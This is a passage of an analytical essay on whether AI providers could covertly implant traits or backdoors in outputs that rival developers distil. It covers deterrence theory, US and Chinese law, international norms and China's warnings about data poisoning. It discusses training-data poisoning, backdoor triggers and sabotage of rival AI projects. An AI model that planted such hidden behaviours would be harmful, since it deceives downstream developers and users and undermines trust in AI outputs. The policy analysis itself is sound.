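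American diplomacy would also suffer. According to TechRadar, the State Department has sent its posts a cable about the risks of using models distilled from American ones. That warning is easier to believe if the risks come from missing safeguards than if an American company or agency created some of them on purpose.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that major powers would sabotage a rival's most threatening AI projects rather than let it gain overwhelming dominance. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". States could start with spying and covert interference, such as tampering with training data, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to physical strikes on data centres. A state that expects this response from its rivals has less reason to race for dominance.

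An implanted trait would be one of the mildest forms of covert interference in this scheme, but it would be a poor deterrent, because a target has to know about a threat to be deterred by it, and an implant works only if the target doesn't know where to look. A government could announce that it had the ability without revealing any particular trait, but distillers would then clean their data or train on something else. The announcement might discourage distillation, but that is a much smaller aim than preventing a dangerous bid for dominance. A state making such a bid would also probably be training at the frontier with its own methods, and so would depend less on another country's transcripts.

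Critics doubt the larger strategy too. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND argued in 2025 that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is poor. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas this strategy threatens an attack to stop a rival's progress, which could start the conflict it is supposed to prevent. Jason Ross Arnold argued that states can't reliably see how far a rival's AI project has advanced, so they may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Implants make this worse, because the attacker often can't see whether its own sabotage worked.

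### What the law allows

#### Computer-crime and sabotage law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law on computer crime, makes it an offence to knowingly transmit information and, by doing so, intentionally damage a protected computer without authorisation. It defines damage as impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. Many computers outside the United States count as protected. A prosecutor could argue that implanting a trait impairs the integrity of the student model. The provider would reply that it broke into nothing, that the distiller asked for the text, and that the distiller alone chose to train on it. No court appears to have settled this.

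The provider's intention would matter a great deal. A provider that shortened a reasoning trace to protect its own product could plausibly call the measure defensive. Designing a trait to make a ministry's software fail looks much more like an attack. In the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, Congress authorised companies to take defensive measures but excluded those that substantially harm other people's systems or data without their consent.

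US sabotage statutes are less relevant because they mostly protect American defence, and the main peacetime provision requires intent to harm that defence. A provider targeting a Chinese agency would lack that intent even if the trait later reached an American defence contractor, though the contractor might still be able to sue for negligence.

China could apply its own laws. Its criminal code punishes interference with computer systems that has serious consequences, and its counter-espionage law covers cyberattacks on state bodies by foreign intelligence organisations or people working with them. Chinese prosecutors would struggle to reach an executive in California, but they could more easily act against employees who travelled to China and any business the provider had there.

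The computer-crime law's exemption for lawfully authorised intelligence work might protect an American intelligence agency that ran the operation. The operation would probably count as covert action, which requires a written finding by the president and a report to Congress. American law also forbids covert action intended to influence public opinion or politics in the United States. A political trait aimed at a Chinese ministry wouldn't have that intent, but the agency would have to approve it knowing that it might also reach Americans who use the published weights.

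#### Rules between states

The United Nations Charter prohibits the use of force, but an implanted trait with no physical effects would almost certainly not count as force. International law also prohibits coercive intervention in matters a state is entitled to decide for itself. These would normally include how it runs a ministry or a benefits system, though human rights law limits how it may treat its people. It is unclear whether implanting the trait would be coercive, because the developer chose to train on the text and the state was deceived rather than forced.

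Governments also disagree about whether a cyber operation that falls short of a use of force can violate sovereignty. France considers some such operations violations, while the United Kingdom doesn't accept a separate rule of sovereignty for cyberspace. Allies could therefore disagree about whether the same operation is lawful.

A state may sometimes respond to another state's unlawful act with a countermeasure that would otherwise be unlawful. The countermeasure must be proportionate, aim to make the other state comply with its obligations, and be reversible as far as possible. Before acting, the injured state must normally demand that the other state stop. A secret trait in widely copied weights fits these conditions poorly. The United States would also have to show that China was legally responsible for the distillation. The advisory alleges only that the Chinese government was probably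 aware of it, which is much less than directing it. Companies have no right to take countermeasures of their own.

In 2015, a UN group of government experts, including Americans and Chinese, agreed that states should try to prevent the use of "harmful hidden functions" in technology products. The norm isn't binding, but an implanted trait would be very close to what it describes.

#### Does advice make a company a state agent?

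A provider that followed the agencies' recommendation to alter responses might be acting for the United States. Under rules drafted by the International Law Commission, a state is responsible for what a private party does on its instructions, or under its direction or control. In a 1986 case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice required the state to have had effective control over the operations in question.

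A public recommendation that a company may ignore doesn't meet that standard. The advisory's stated purpose is also to reduce what distillers gain, not to plant a behaviour in a government's model. The case would change if an agency chose the accounts, designed the trait or paid for the work. A state can also become responsible for private conduct by later adopting it as its own, for example if officials publicly claimed credit for the sabotage.

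The Chinese government could respond before a court decided this. It could cite the advisory as evidence that the American government had encouraged companies to tamper with their outputs, and the distinction between advice and instructions might matter little in a political crisis.

### How China has responded

China's commerce ministry has threatened at least twice to retaliate for American action over distillation. In July, after American officials raised the possibility of investigations and sanctions, it accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures, according to Reuters' *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism'* (2026). CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States* describes a July statement as the first direct government response to the accusations about Kimi K3. The ministry denied that Chinese companies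 had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries.

After the September advisory, China's foreign ministry dismissed the allegations as smears, Stan (2026) reported in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The commerce ministry said that China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). In the full statement, which Sinocism (2026) published in translation, the ministry also criticised broad geographic restrictions in American user agreements as unfair terms and said that American companies had disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models.

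The reporter's question mentioned the advisory's defensive measures, but the ministry's answer didn't discuss altered or poisoned outputs. Even so, an implant in a state's own system would almost certainly meet the ministry's description of suppression. China has also carried out such threats in other disputes. In August, it imposed sanctions in response to an American ban on Chinese drone imports and to import restrictions on 43 Chinese companies over forced labour, according to Fortune (2026).

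#### Warnings about foreign data

China's Ministry of State Security, which handles intelligence at home and abroad, has warned about polluted AI data in general. In August 2025, it said that false information, fabricated narratives and biased views in training data could endanger national security (Zou, 2025, *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*). State security authorities issued another warning in April 2026 (Global Times, 2026, *China’s state security authorities warn of AI-enabled data poisoning risks*). A machine-written OECD database entry from that week, *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), mentions a covert industry that plants false data and backdoors in large models, and foreign interference that adds to the risk.

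In June, the ministry issued warnings about the relay services that give Chinese users access to foreign models. The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026) reports that these covered leaked data, cheaper models sold as premium ones, and hidden access to users' devices. The "backdoors" were in the relay software, not in a model's behaviour. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* describes further warnings about grey-market access to models such as Claude Fable, while American companies were adopting cheaper Chinese models.

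These warnings suggest that Chinese security officials would take seriously an accusation that an American provider had planted traits through its outputs, although none of the warnings, as reported, makes that accusation. Lohn thinks the officials will have noticed both the research on planting a trigger with 250 documents and the leaked Anthropic code. Inserting fake tool definitions is much less serious than planting a political trait, but a suspicious government might not make that distinction.

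#### What China could do in return

China could respond to an implant with sanctions or by copying the method. A Chinese developer that publishes a model's weights can install a backdoor directly, test it and release the model to users in the United States. If American companies also train on Chinese models' outputs, as the commerce ministry says, they are exposed to implants in those outputs too. An exchange of implants could therefore favour the side whose open models are used more abroad.

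The United States would also find it harder to object when other states poison training data. In 2025, the NSA published guidance that lists deliberately poisoned training data as a threat, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). The US government could say that its own targets had taken the data without permission, whereas a hostile state would be poisoning data that honest developers used. That difference is real, but other governments would decide for themselves which copying was illicit and which foreign models deserved sabotage.
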